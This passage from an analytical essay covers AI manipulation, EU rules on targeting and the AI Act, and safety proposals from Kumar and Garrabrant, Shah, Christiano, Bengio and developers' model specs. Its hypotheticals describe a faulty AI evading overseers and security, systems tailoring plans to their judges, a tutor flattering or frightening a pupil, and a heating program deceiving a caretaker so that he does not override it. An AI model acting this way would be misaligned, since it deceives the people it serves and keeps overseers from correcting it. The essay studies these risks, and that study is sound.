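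The Digital Services Act has a simpler rule for online platforms. The law firm Baker McKenzie dates the Act's restrictions to 17 February 2024. Article 26 bars platforms from showing anyone advertisements, political or not, based on profiling with special categories of data. Article 28, which Bird & Bird's *DSA* quotes, bans all advertising based on profiling with a user's personal data if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. *Recital 69*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban on sensitive profiling, refers to targeting that may appeal to people's vulnerabilities.

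Lawyers disagree about whether consent should make an exception. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons complains that the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) rule out explicit consent and may prevent legitimate uses of such data in specialised sectors. The advertiser's motives seem to matter even less. In CDT's *Joint Statement against X's Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025), campaign groups accused the social network X of allowing sensitive targeting, which they said was incompatible with the Act "regardless of intent".

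### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act mostly takes the other approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes it as banning practices, not technology. Point (a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Point (b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both points include the significant harm requirement mentioned earlier, and both require the system to have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. Under point (a), the distortion must result from an appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision.

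The words "or the effect" matter for cases like Brignull's automatically chosen web page, which may mislead people even though nobody intended it to. One could still argue about whether such a technique is "purposefully" manipulative under point (a), but point (b) does not contain that word.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* justify these bans partly as a way to prevent systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends", which is close to the Kantian objection to manipulation. The Commission expects chatbot providers to prevent manipulation through measures such as safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use and user control. It does not specifically ask them to keep the chatbot ignorant of its users.

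These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since that August. A year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, but according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it rolled back nothing already in force. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the law adds two prohibitions to Article 5 from 2 December 2026.

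### Limits on knowledge as a precaution

The two kinds of rule give different results. If a party sends a truthful, well-argued message about school funding to voters it has profiled by religion, it breaks Article 18 of the advertising regulation, even though it may not have manipulated anyone. If it sends a dishonest message to every voter in the country without using personal data, Article 18 does not apply, because the regulation does not govern the content of advertisements.

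The second lender may escape the ban on sensitive profiling too. Gambling losses and debts are not special categories of data, although evidence of an addiction might count as health data. Yet a charity could not use such profiling on a platform to find people with a particular illness and tell them about free treatment. If the lender uses AI to choose his customers, point (b) of Article 5 fits him better, since he exploits their economic situation. But an authority would have to show that he distorted their behaviour and that significant harm was at least likely. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, notes that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment, and the Commission wants a narrow reading because the fines are so high.

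The main advantage of limiting knowledge is that an authority can enforce the limit without establishing the advertiser's motives or what the voter would otherwise have decided. To apply Article 18, it has to find out which data the advertiser used, where they came from and what the person agreed to. That can make the rule sensible even if targeting people by religion is often harmless. The advantage shrinks when sensitive facts can be inferred from ordinary ones. An advertiser may keep no record of anyone's religion and still run a system that has learned to sort people by it.

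Lawmakers also kept these limits narrow. The limits apply to advertising, and the advertising regulation allows targeting by less sensitive data with consent because, according to its preamble, such targeting can help to inform citizens. Even so, the limits may have considerable drawbacks. *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, an encyclopedia article, cites reports that Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political advertisements in the European Union, which would affect honest campaigns as well as manipulative ones. The regulation also imposes labelling and record-keeping duties, so the limits on targeting may not be the only reason for those decisions.

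The AI Act also limits what AI may be used to learn about people. Article 5 forbids using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A human tutor who sees the pupil frown can slow down and try another example, but an AI tutor in her school is not allowed to infer from her face that she is frustrated, even if it would use the information only to explain percentages better.

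## The case for keeping models of people out of AI systems

The AI Act stops a school's AI tutor from reading a pupil's feelings in her face. In their 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant asked whether developers could go much further and build advanced AI with no model of people at all. They had in mind *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that could handle a very wide range of intellectual work. Most researchers who wanted to make AGI safe planned to have it learn what people want, because nobody knows how to write human values down completely. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this plan carries its own risks.

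Proponents of keeping models of people out of AI systems distinguish what people would want on reflection from how they judge whether they are getting it. A program that predicts very accurately whether people will say yes or no to a proposal has a model of their approval, but people sometimes approve of things that turn out badly.

### The city transit plan

Suppose an AGI is to design a mass transit system for a new city. Its engineers are not sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data about an invented city, then on data about stranger ones. Each time it produces a sensible-looking plan with supporting arguments and figures. The engineers must decide whether to run it on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

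Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far people can trust their own judgement of an AI system's plans depends partly on whether the system models people. Suppose engineers ask a system to plan a city's transport. If it knows about trains and traffic but nothing about the engineers, a plan that looks good to them probably is good. If it also models their judgement, its plans will suit the city in some ways and the engineers' tastes in others. Where the city's needs and their tastes differ, the engineers can't tell which the plan serves, because their own judgement is the only test they have.

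Suppose 40 of every 100 plans a system produces are good, and the engineers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. They pass 36 good plans and 6 bad ones, so about 86 per cent of the approved plans are good. A second system produces just as many good plans, but it has learned what engineers like, and they approve 80 per cent of its bad ones. They pass 36 good plans and 48 bad ones, so only about 43 per cent of the approved plans are good, barely more than the 40 per cent they would get with no check at all.

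Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem in terms of *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The more a system's output reflects human judgement, the less independent human judgement is as a check on it. They compare this to an exam, where a student's mark shows fairly well what she knows if she studied the subject, but may be higher and show less if she studied past papers.

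Leaving out the human model does not entirely remove the risk that a system will mislead its judges. When engineers reject a bad plan, they alter the system and try again, and after many rounds they may keep a version whose faults they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection effect to be much weaker than the effect of modeling the judges, because it acts only between versions. A system that models its judges can adjust every plan to them.

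The audit argument seems right about a system that developers have trained to win approval. It is weaker against a system that understands people but is not trying to please them. The pupil's tutor knows what would convince her, but this does not make his answer of 75 less reliable, because he does not choose his answers by what she will accept. So the argument depends on an assumption about the system's objective as well as its human model. Kumar and Garrabrant's next argument gives a reason not to count on the objective being right.

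### Bugs and neighbouring designs

Even with a complete theory of safe AI, programmers could make mistakes in applying it. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine the systems that might result, arranged by how far each departs from the intended design. The first AGI may well differ slightly from that design, so the designs close to it need to be safe too. A mistake changes how the system uses its knowledge, and some knowledge is more dangerous to misuse.

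One example is a sign error, which makes a system minimise what it should maximise. If the objective concerned abstract puzzles, the system might avoid solving them. If it concerned human preferences, the system would try to bring about what people least want. Another danger is that outsiders could gain by threatening what a system values on people's behalf.

A model of people also makes it easier to manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A faulty system might try to hide its activity from its overseers or get round their security, and a good model of their psychology would help it predict what they will overlook.

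The man who taught the pupil on Monday and swindled her on Tuesday illustrates the claim, since he didn't need to learn anything new in between. In the simpler example of the boundary between 0 and 1, a programmer can turn the teacher into the deceiver by changing the target from 0.60 to 0.40 and leaving the model of the learner alone. The argument that teachers and manipulators can share a capability helps the case for withholding it, because a small error in the objective may be enough to turn a teacher into a manipulator.

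However, being close in this sense does not make the error likely. A single wrong sign can ruin a program, but testers often notice such a mistake quickly. The worrying mistakes are those that leave the system appearing to work, and a system that can predict its testers is better able to appear to work when it doesn't.

Kumar and Garrabrant have two further concerns that do not depend on manipulation. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts how people pursue goals might develop parts that pursue their own goals. They think human modelling increases the second risk only slightly.

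### What such a system would lose

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to say what a system without human models would be used for. It might be very good at proving theorems, but people would still have to use those theorems to make the future better, and giving a few people a very powerful tool does not guarantee that they will.

Information about people is also hard to keep out of an AI system, because tasks contain hints about whoever set them. A transit system is built for passengers, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who wrote them.

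Another difficulty is specifying the task, because people who try to write out an objective in full tend to omit things that people care about. A planner told only to shorten journeys might run a noisy rail line past a hospital. Researchers would like the machine to work out what they meant, but it is hard to see how it could without modelling them. Finally, modelling people may give the best performance. Some skills that developers want to automate are human skills, which may be hard to separate from information about human preferences.

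The transit example runs into these difficulties. A planner needs to know when people travel to work and how far they will walk to a station, but not which charts impress engineers. Developers might therefore withhold only the knowledge about engineers. Kumar and Garrabrant instead say that a project should decide early whether modelling humans is a good idea, then do it very well if it is and not at all if it isn't. This advice makes most sense if a system that understands passengers could soon work out how engineers think.

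Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim their arguments are decisive. They mainly ask for more practical research, because most of the concrete safety proposals of the time relied on human judgement. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue and a person decides who won. They suggest that some results from such work might carry over if an algorithm replaced the person. They also want more work on methods that need no human model, such as measuring a system's side effects or containing it securely.

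### Telling physics from people

By 2021, Garrabrant had changed his mind about what "close" should mean. In a conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, he said that the important thing was whether an overseer could distinguish a system that models people from one that manipulates them, rather than how easily the first might turn into the second.

Garrabrant thought that after perhaps 20 years of effort, engineers might be able to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people by looking inside a system while it works. He saw no hope of telling whether a highly capable system was modeling people legitimately or to manipulate them. The practical rule would then be to forbid all thinking about people and have any sign of it trigger an alarm. A system built for physics would have few innocent reasons to trigger the alarm, but an AI tutor would trigger it constantly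 because tutoring requires thinking about the student.

Garrabrant accepts that capability does not separate teaching from manipulation. His rule would forbid all modelling of people, including some he considers legitimate. He restricts capability because he expects overseers to be able to see it. A later section covers whether they could see a system's aims instead.

Garrabrant wanted a way to inspect AI systems for knowledge of people, which he compared to testing a credit-scoring program for racial bias. A lender can test whether an applicant's race can be recovered from the program's internal calculations, and retrain the program until it can't. Garrabrant wanted a much better test than this, and he admitted that nobody had yet invented the concept it would need.

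One obstacle is that general facts about human psychology do not vary from case to case, so engineers cannot check whether the system's calculations vary with them. The lender can do this for race because race varies from one applicant to the next. But engineers cannot retrain the system in a world where people distrust confident speakers and compare the results.

### Where a safeguard belongs

A shopkeeper who locks up his arsenic is in much the same position as the householder who fits a lock. Chemists and poisoners may know the same things about arsenic, and the shopkeeper can't tell which a customer is.

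The cupboard is a good safeguard partly because the shopkeeper can lock up the arsenic and go on selling everything else. Apple pips can release cyanide, but nobody could keep them off the market without restricting apples too. The shopkeeper can also count the bottles of arsenic, but he could not check which customers know how to recognise a deadly mushroom. Finally, few people need arsenic. Kitchen knives are just as easy to lock up and count, but too many people cook with them. A restriction of this kind makes sense when the restricted item can be separated from what people want to keep, its presence can be checked, and most people can do without it.

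Developers already have reason to consider restricting what AI systems know. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes filters that keep weapons-related content out of training data, although honest scientists may use some of the same knowledge. For harm to users' mental health, its priorities instead include preventing models from reinforcing harmful beliefs, running trials of the effects on users, and monitoring to identify people who may be vulnerable. These measures do not keep a system ignorant of people, and the monitoring requires someone to learn more about users.

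How much loss is acceptable from a ban on modeling people depends on the alternative. Suppose 1,000 systems model people and 10 of them manipulate. An inspection for manipulation catches 5 of the 10 and wrongly stops 90 of the 990 honest systems. A ban stops all 1,000. The ban stops 5 more manipulators and 900 more honest systems than the inspection does, so it is better only if each manipulator does more than 180 times as much harm as an honest system does good. Without an inspection, that threshold falls to 99 times. If the inspection catches 9 of the 10 and still wrongly stops 90 honest systems, the threshold rises to 900 times.

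Garrabrant's pessimism about inspection supports a ban, and so does the belief that a manipulative AGI could do enormous harm. Someone who expects inspections to improve, or who is thinking of a homework chatbot that might trick a user out of five euros, has much less reason to want one.

These figures depend on the ban working, but a capable system may develop the models of people that its developers left out.

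### Facts that a system can work out

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, considered this problem in 2021. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions by rewarding the answers that people judge correct. The system might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what a person would say, which could be easier. The two methods give different answers only when people are mistaken. If the developers hid enough information about people from the system, predicting their answers might become so hard that the system learned to answer honestly instead.

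Christiano agreed that a system with no information about people could not answer questions by reusing a model of people. But he expected some information to leak in, since anything people make reveals a little about how they think. The system may also be able to work out how people see the world from the training questions and their approved answers alone, and the developers can't hide those from it.

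He was also uneasy about any plan that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps growing more capable. He preferred to look for methods that work even if the system understands people well, and would return to hiding information only if those methods failed. A later section covers the evidence on whether developers can remove a human model at all.

### Shah's replies

Shah agreed with Garrabrant that modelling people is close to manipulating them, and he too would rather see developers apply AI to physics and engineering than to sales and marketing. But he thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people supply the feedback in training. On this view, developers can limit how much a system models people by choosing its task, without giving up human feedback.

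Shah qualified this during the conversation. Someone who marks only a system's final answers reveals little about herself, but someone who comments on each step of its reasoning reveals what she finds convincing. He guessed that such comments might give a sales system perhaps 1 per cent more information about people, and a physics system ten times as much, a figure he said he had made up.

Human comments on how a system reasons are a large part of what human oversight offers. Without them, something like evolution would have to produce the system's ways of reasoning, and it might settle on methods that nobody understands. Garrabrant accepted this as a real risk. He was unsure how it compared with the risk from human models, and thought both deserved study.

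Shah also doubted that keeping a system ignorant of people would protect against harm for long. He thought this ignorance might make a system safer if the system was only somewhat more capable than a human. But he thought a far more capable system that sought resources would have a reason to study the world, including people, and could learn about them quickly. In that case, he would prefer a system that human overseers had trained to be helpful.

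His broadest objection was that the approach matters only in some futures. In an earlier response to the post, he measured what a system knows about its users' wishes in *bits*, each of which halves the range of things it might do. Ten bits narrow the range to about a thousandth, and twenty to about a millionth. A very useful assistant needs many bits, and a system that has them understands people well. Developers who leave out this knowledge will make less useful products, and their competitors will probably not do the same.

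Shah concluded that the research would help mainly if the whole world agreed not to build the more useful systems, or if one developer got so far ahead that it could stop others from building dangerous ones. That developer would also need a plan for stopping them that did not require its AI to predict how society would react. In the conversation, he guessed that approaches using human oversight were more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

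Garrabrant thought that every plan he knew of looked bad and that few people were exploring this one, which could justify some research even if it would probably fail. Shah's objection is strong for general assistants, especially now that developers train the most widely used ones on human writing. It is much weaker for specialised systems. A program like AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, loses very little by leaving people out, and Shah himself gave it as an example of AI doing excellent science without modelling people.

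### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a proposal similar to Kumar and Garrabrant's. A general system would produce training data for a narrow one, and developers would choose a field that gave the narrow system no expertise in persuasion or hacking. The narrow system might then be superhuman at its job but unable to escape human control by itself. The paper also warns that narrow systems with complementary skills might collude.

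*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly proposes language models restricted to a single field, "designed to exclude, not merely to include". Developers would select the training data by field, and the model would reject questions about anything else. Whether this keeps out models of people depends on the field. A language model restricted to pipeline corrosion might contain little information about people, but one restricted to advertising would need a great deal.

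A domain limit can apply even to a model of people. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) presents models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers acknowledge that such models could be misused, but think that training on abstract laboratory tasks limits the risk. They have released the code and the trained models, so a developer that kept models of people out of its own systems would not prevent others from using them.

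The main proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is *Scientist AI*, a system that forms theories about the world and estimates how probable different answers are. According to the paper, dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act and goals. The safeguard is therefore to give Scientist AI no goals and very little ability to act, though it could still know a great deal about people. The paper warns that someone might misuse the system to model voters or write propaganda tailored to them, and proposes a further check to block answers that are too likely to cause harm.

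Bengio (2026) argues in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the predictor at the centre of this design could predict agents and their actions without being an agent. If someone in its training text expressed a goal, the predictor would treat the statement as evidence to explain rather than adopt the goal. Bengio acknowledges that people could still use the predictor as part of a system that does pursue goals. LawZero, the research organisation developing Scientist AI, takes as a design principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about what happens in it.

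LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* starts from a problem much like the one in the transit example. Developers train assistants to please people, which can lead the assistants to flatter users and acquire goals nobody intended. Kumar and Garrabrant would build systems that do not know what pleases people, whereas LawZero would let the predictor learn as much about people as it can but never train it to please them.

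## The case for resting safety on an AI's objectives and rules of conduct

The philosophical accounts seem to favour LawZero's choice, which is to control what developers train a system to do and not what it knows about people. If the tutor and the swindler differ in their means, their aim or their respect for the pupil's reason, it is natural to think that a safeguard should work on the same things in an AI system:

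1. Means, aim or respect separates teaching from manipulation, and capability does not.
2. So safety from manipulation must rest on a system's objective and on rules about its means.

Respect has no obvious counterpart in a program, but a rule that the system must give people reasons they can examine comes close.

The conclusion needs another premise. The better candidate is that controlling a system's objective and conduct prevents more manipulation than withholding its model of humans does, for the same loss of useful work. The other candidate, that a safeguard should always work on whatever makes an act wrong, is false, because the householder's lock is a good safeguard even though it does nothing about intentions.

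The philosophical claim gives this premise some support. A perfect rule against manipulation would leave honest teaching intact, whereas withholding the listener model removes an ability that both teaching and manipulation use. But real rules have gaps, and a later section covers whether anyone can check a system's objective. The premise may therefore be true of only some systems.

### One tutor and four tactics

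Imagine an AI tutor helping the pupil with percentages. It uses a single listener model to predict how she will respond to four tactics. It can explain why the price ends at 75, flatter her by praising whatever she writes, teach her a trick, or frighten her into studying by exaggerating what will happen if she fails. The trick is to square the percentage, divide by 100 and subtract the result from 100. This gives 75 for a rise and fall of 50 per cent, but it doesn't work when the rise and the fall differ.

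| Tactic | Today's test (out of 100) | Pupil's rating of the tutor (out of 10) | Later test of understanding (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 70 | 6 | 70 |
| Flatter | 55 | 9 | 50 |
| Teach a trick | 85 | 7 | 40 |
| Frighten | 75 | 3 | 75 |

With the same listener model, the tutor behaves differently under different objectives. If its objective is a high score on today's test, it teaches the student the trick. If its objective is a high rating, it flatters her. If a developer decides that both objectives are mistaken and rewards later understanding, which is what a good teacher cares about, the tutor frightens her because fear keeps her studying.

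Combining the measures does not reliably select the explanation. Suppose the developer multiplies the rating by ten, so that all three measures run to 100, and adds them up. The trick still has the highest total on today's test and the rating, flattery on the rating and later understanding, and fear on the two tests. When all three measures are added, the explanation comes first with 200 points, against 195 for flattery, 195 for the trick and 180 for fear. But that lead depends on the exact scores, since flattery would get 201 if the pupil enjoyed it a little more and rated it 9.6.

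A rule about which methods the tutor may use is more dependable. If the developer forbids flattery and false alarms and rewards later understanding, the tutor explains the material. Under this rule the pupil later scores 70 instead of 75, and someone who thinks well-meant manipulation is sometimes justified might not accept that loss.

The rule must be paired with a good objective. A tutor that is forbidden to use flattery or fear, but maximises today's score or the pupil's rating, teaches the trick. This is poor teaching but not manipulation, since the trick works and the pupil can check it. The developer could also exclude the trick by requiring the tutor to give reasons that the pupil can follow. In this example, that would leave only the explanation, but a real tutor could explain percentages in hundreds of ways and would need an objective to choose among them.

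One might object that a complete objective would make a separate rule unnecessary, because it would already give weight to the pupil's peace of mind and her interest in not being misled. This is partly a dispute about what "objective" means. If the word covers everything the developer trains the system to achieve or avoid, it includes rules on means, and in that sense safety can rest on objectives alone.

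But a penalty, unlike a ban, can stop working if manipulation becomes more effective. Suppose the developer takes 6 points off for frightening the pupil. Frightening her then scores 69, one point less than explaining. If the tutor learns to frighten her more effectively and raises her later score to 78, frightening her scores 72 after the penalty, which is again higher than explaining. A ban rules out frightening her however well it works. The developer has to guess how effective manipulation will become in order to set a penalty. A ban removes the need for that guess, but the developer has to describe what it forbids.

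### Removing the incentive

Developers could also try to design the objective so that a system gains nothing by influencing people in the wrong way. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) explain how to look for such gains. A system's goal and its surroundings together produce secondary objectives, which they call incentives, and a diagram can reveal them. Arrows run from the system's action to the things it affects, and from those to its score. If a path runs from the tutor's words through the pupil's fear to her later test result, the tutor can have an incentive to control her fear.

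Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to cut such routes. They start with parts of the world they call *delicate*, which are easy to harm on purpose and hard to write a good objective for, such as a person's political beliefs. Nobody wants to list the beliefs that a recommendation system should encourage, so Farquhar and colleagues would rather give the system no incentive to change people's political beliefs at all.

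They do this by changing how the system scores its options. Call the action *a* and the delicate state *Z*. An ordinary system scores an action by its full effect, including whatever it gains by changing *Z*:

score of *a* = U(*a*, *Z* as it would be after *a*)

With a *path-specific objective*, the score uses the value that *Z* would have had if the system had taken some default action instead:

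score of *a* = U(*a*, *Z* as it would be after the default action)

The action may still change *Z*, but the system gets no credit for anything it achieves that way.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it scores the short way as if the person were still standing there. That makes the short way worth nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short way, because its objective doesn't reward it for keeping anyone in place. A fuller score that subtracts 11 points for pushing the person gives the ordinary agent −1 and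 the path-specific agent 1, although neither agent uses that score to choose its actions.

In this case a penalty for barging would have worked just as well, as they acknowledge. The method is meant for cases where nobody can say what the penalty should be.

The AI tutor might be such a case. Suppose the developer treats the pupil's mood as delicate, and the default action is to set an exercise without comment. Frightening her raises her later score only because she worries and studies more. With her worry held at its usual level, the tutor might predict that frightening her would lead to a score of 45. The predicted score for the explanation might fall from 70 to 65, because some of its benefit came from cheering her up, but it would now be much the higher of the two. The tutor would then choose the explanation without the developer having to list any forbidden tactics.

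However, the method would also remove the tutor's incentive to give honest warnings. If a pupil isn't ready for Friday's exam, a good teacher tells her so, and the warning works partly because it worries her. The scoring distinguishes influences by how they work on the pupil, and a justified fear works the same way as an exaggerated one. On Noggle's account, whether the warning is manipulative depends on whether the fear is justified.

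The developer also can't treat everything in the pupil's mind as delicate, because a tutor with no incentive to change the pupil's beliefs would have no incentive to teach her. Someone has to decide which changes teaching should bring about, and understanding and mood are hard to separate. Farquhar and colleagues list related difficulties: it is often unclear how to divide the real world into the variables of a diagram, beliefs are hard to observe, and deciding which parts of the world are delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

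Even a correct diagram does not guarantee safety. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulated article recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. An ordinary system gradually encouraged tastes that were easier to predict. Path-specific objectives slowed this change without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but they did not stop it. Even random recommendations shifted the users' tastes somewhat.

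The method therefore protects people only if side effects on them are unlikely to be harmful, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. In their example, a system with no incentive to change a user's views might still show him radicalising material because he is likely to click on it. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but say stability is hard to prove.

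Withholding knowledge of people can also make it harder to control an AI's objectives. To apply the method properly, the developer has to estimate how the pupil's mood would have changed if the tutor had acted differently. Experiments alone generally can't establish this over more than one step, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions. A cruder version assumes that the pupil stays as she was at the start. In a related proposal, a system learns what a user likes, and the developer then freezes that record and scores recommendations against it. Changing the user's tastes therefore doesn't improve the score, but the proposal still depends on a model of the user. A developer who refused to build any model of people could at best use rough versions of the method.

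### What developers have written down

Nobody could draw a complete diagram for a general chatbot, which may discuss almost anything with almost anyone, so developers also write rules in ordinary language. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which defines manipulation as trying to influence people's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency".

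Anthropic considers it legitimate for Claude to persuade people by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and sound arguments, and appealing to emotions or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude should not use bribes to convince people that something is true, or techniques that exploit their psychological weaknesses or biases. These rules would allow an accurate warning about Friday's exam but not an exaggerated one, a distinction the path-specific tutor could not make.

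Anthropic also does not want Claude to palter, which means creating false impressions with technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading framing. The deceiver who used two true labels to teach a boundary of 0.40 would break this rule. Claude may still choose its words for their effect. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness and the owner asks whether anything could have saved it, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could. It may point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared. Like the surgeon, Claude chooses what to emphasise because of how the listener will respond, so whether it breaks the rule depends on whether the listener comes away with a false belief.

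These rules cover Claude's own sincere assertions. It can write a one-sided essay on request or compile a report on manipulative tactics. Whether it should help one person influence another depends on separate principles about avoiding harm. Anthropic leaves the capability to manipulate in place and tries to control its use.

Anthropic also offers a test based on disclosure, in which it is a red flag for manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable sharing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person would be upset to find out. The AI tutor could apply this test by imagining telling the pupil what it was doing. "I praised your work so that you would rate me highly" fails, and so does "I exaggerated the danger to make you study". The trick probably passes, because a pupil with a test this afternoon may be delighted to hear about a shortcut, even if the tutor adds that it won't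 help her next month.

The first half of the test resembles the hidden-influence account, but the second half also covers some open tactics. The man who drinks in front of his recovering colleague hides nothing, yet she has good reason to be upset. The test can still flag good teaching or miss manipulation. The pupil might be embarrassed to learn that her tutor began with an easy problem because she is easily discouraged, and another pupil might be grateful, once she had passed, that the tutor had frightened her. The test is probably only a heuristic, as Anthropic calls it.

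To apply the test, Claude has to predict how someone would react to learning what it is doing, which requires a model of people. Withholding that model would make manipulation harder, but it would also make the rule harder to follow.

Anthropic gives Claude seven hard constraints, which no instruction or argument should lead it to break, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. None of them bans manipulation or requires honesty in general, although one bans helping with an illegitimate seizure of extreme power. But Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like a hard constraint. If Claude follows this closely, the rule against manipulation should work more like the ban in the tutor example than like the penalty of 6 points.

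The hard constraints limit what Claude does and do not give it goals to promote. The same distinction matters for manipulation. A system with the goal of reducing the total amount of manipulation might frighten the pupil with a false story to keep her away from the swindler. A rule against manipulating people would not allow that. Anthropic accepts that limits of this kind sometimes have unattractive results, because it wants Claude's behaviour to be predictable. A system can also always obey all of these limits at once by declining to act. But a tutor that always declined would not teach the pupil anything, which is another reason why rules on means can't replace an objective.

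In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI publicly commits not to allow people to use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. This commitment is about how OpenAI will govern the use of its models, whereas Anthropic's rules mainly concern how Claude itself talks to people. OpenAI announced a revision that December, with principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

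In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that its own goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, with some rules that developers and users can't override. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone. The AI tutor example suggests another reason for caution, since a system that pursues people's good without limits on its means may frighten them for their own benefit.

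Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement because strict rules fail in unforeseen situations. It uses strict rules where mistakes would be very harmful, where the system's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the system. OpenAI also expects broader dispositions to matter more as systems become more autonomous, so the two companies disagree less than it might seem.

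OpenAI has also made commitments about objectives. It intends to optimise its models' answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. That would exclude a tutor that flatters a pupil just to keep her coming back, though it wouldn't by itself exclude one that frightens her for her own good.

A company's written rules describe how it wants its models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully comply with the *Model Spec*. One of its explanations is that a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

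### Manipulation as a step towards something else

The AI tutor's objective concerned the pupil, but a system may have reason to manipulate people even if its objective has nothing to do with them. A program that controls a school's heating might have the sole objective of cutting the gas bill, because its developer forgot to include comfort. If it turned the radiators down too far one cold morning, the caretaker would override it. A program that understood the caretaker could keep the bill lower by sending him a false warning that the boiler will fail if he touches the controls.

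His beliefs are not part of the objective, but the program's actions can affect the gas bill by changing them. The same is true of many goals, because people can usually help or get in the way. Klenk similarly argues that wherever people gain from effective influence, as in marketing, politics and social life, they have a strong incentive to switch from rational persuasion to manipulation if manipulation works better.

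Kumar and Garrabrant's point about small mistakes is therefore the most serious objection to relying on objectives. The developer made the same small mistake in both versions of the heating program. When the program has no human model, the caretaker notices the mistake after one cold morning and corrects it. A program with a human model can also influence the caretaker, so the school might stay cold all winter.

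The best reply is that a rule of conduct applies whatever objective a system pursues. If the heating program obeys a rule against misleading people, it can't deceive the caretaker, even though its objective is wrong. Anthropic similarly tells Claude not to deceive or manipulate the people and organisations it takes instructions from, and to influence them only by legitimate means. Its reason is much the same. Training is imperfect and may leave Claude with flawed values that people need to be able to find and correct.

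How much a rule of conduct protects against a bad objective depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the objective is badly wrong and a 1 in 10 chance that the system fails to follow the rule. If the failures are independent, both happen only 1 time in 100. But developers usually use the same kind of training for both. If a single flaw in that training tends to cause both failures, the chance of both happening could be as high as 1 in 10, in which case the rule would add no protection.

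A capable system may also find gaps in a rule. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of manipulative messages and misses the rest at random. If the heating program considers 10 different manipulative messages to the caretaker, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one would get past the filter. If it considers 1,000, it is almost certain to find one. The program only has to keep trying messages and use whichever lowers the gas bill most, so this can happen without any intent to evade the rule. A better human model makes the problem worse, because the program can generate more messages that would work on the caretaker.

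Path-specific objectives address this problem by having the program score its actions as if the caretaker's beliefs would stay as they were. The program would then gain nothing by searching for a message to change them, so the rule would have to stop only the occasional misleading message, not the most effective of a thousand. But this depends on the developer realising that the caretaker's beliefs matter. If the developer's diagram left the caretaker out, the program would still have an incentive to change his beliefs.

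An easier solution for the heating program is to withhold knowledge of how to sway the person who checks its work. Like the transit planner, it can do its job without that knowledge, so the school would lose almost nothing by withholding it, and doing so would help if both the objective and the rule failed. This wouldn't work for the AI tutor, which can't teach the pupil without knowing what she misunderstands and what discourages her.

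## Does one ability persuade equally well towards truth and falsehood?

An AI tutor could use what it knows about a pupil to mislead her as well as to teach her. Aristotle thought people were easier to lead towards the truth than towards a falsehood. If he was right, developers have less to worry about, because the same capability could help both a teacher and a manipulator but would help the teacher more.

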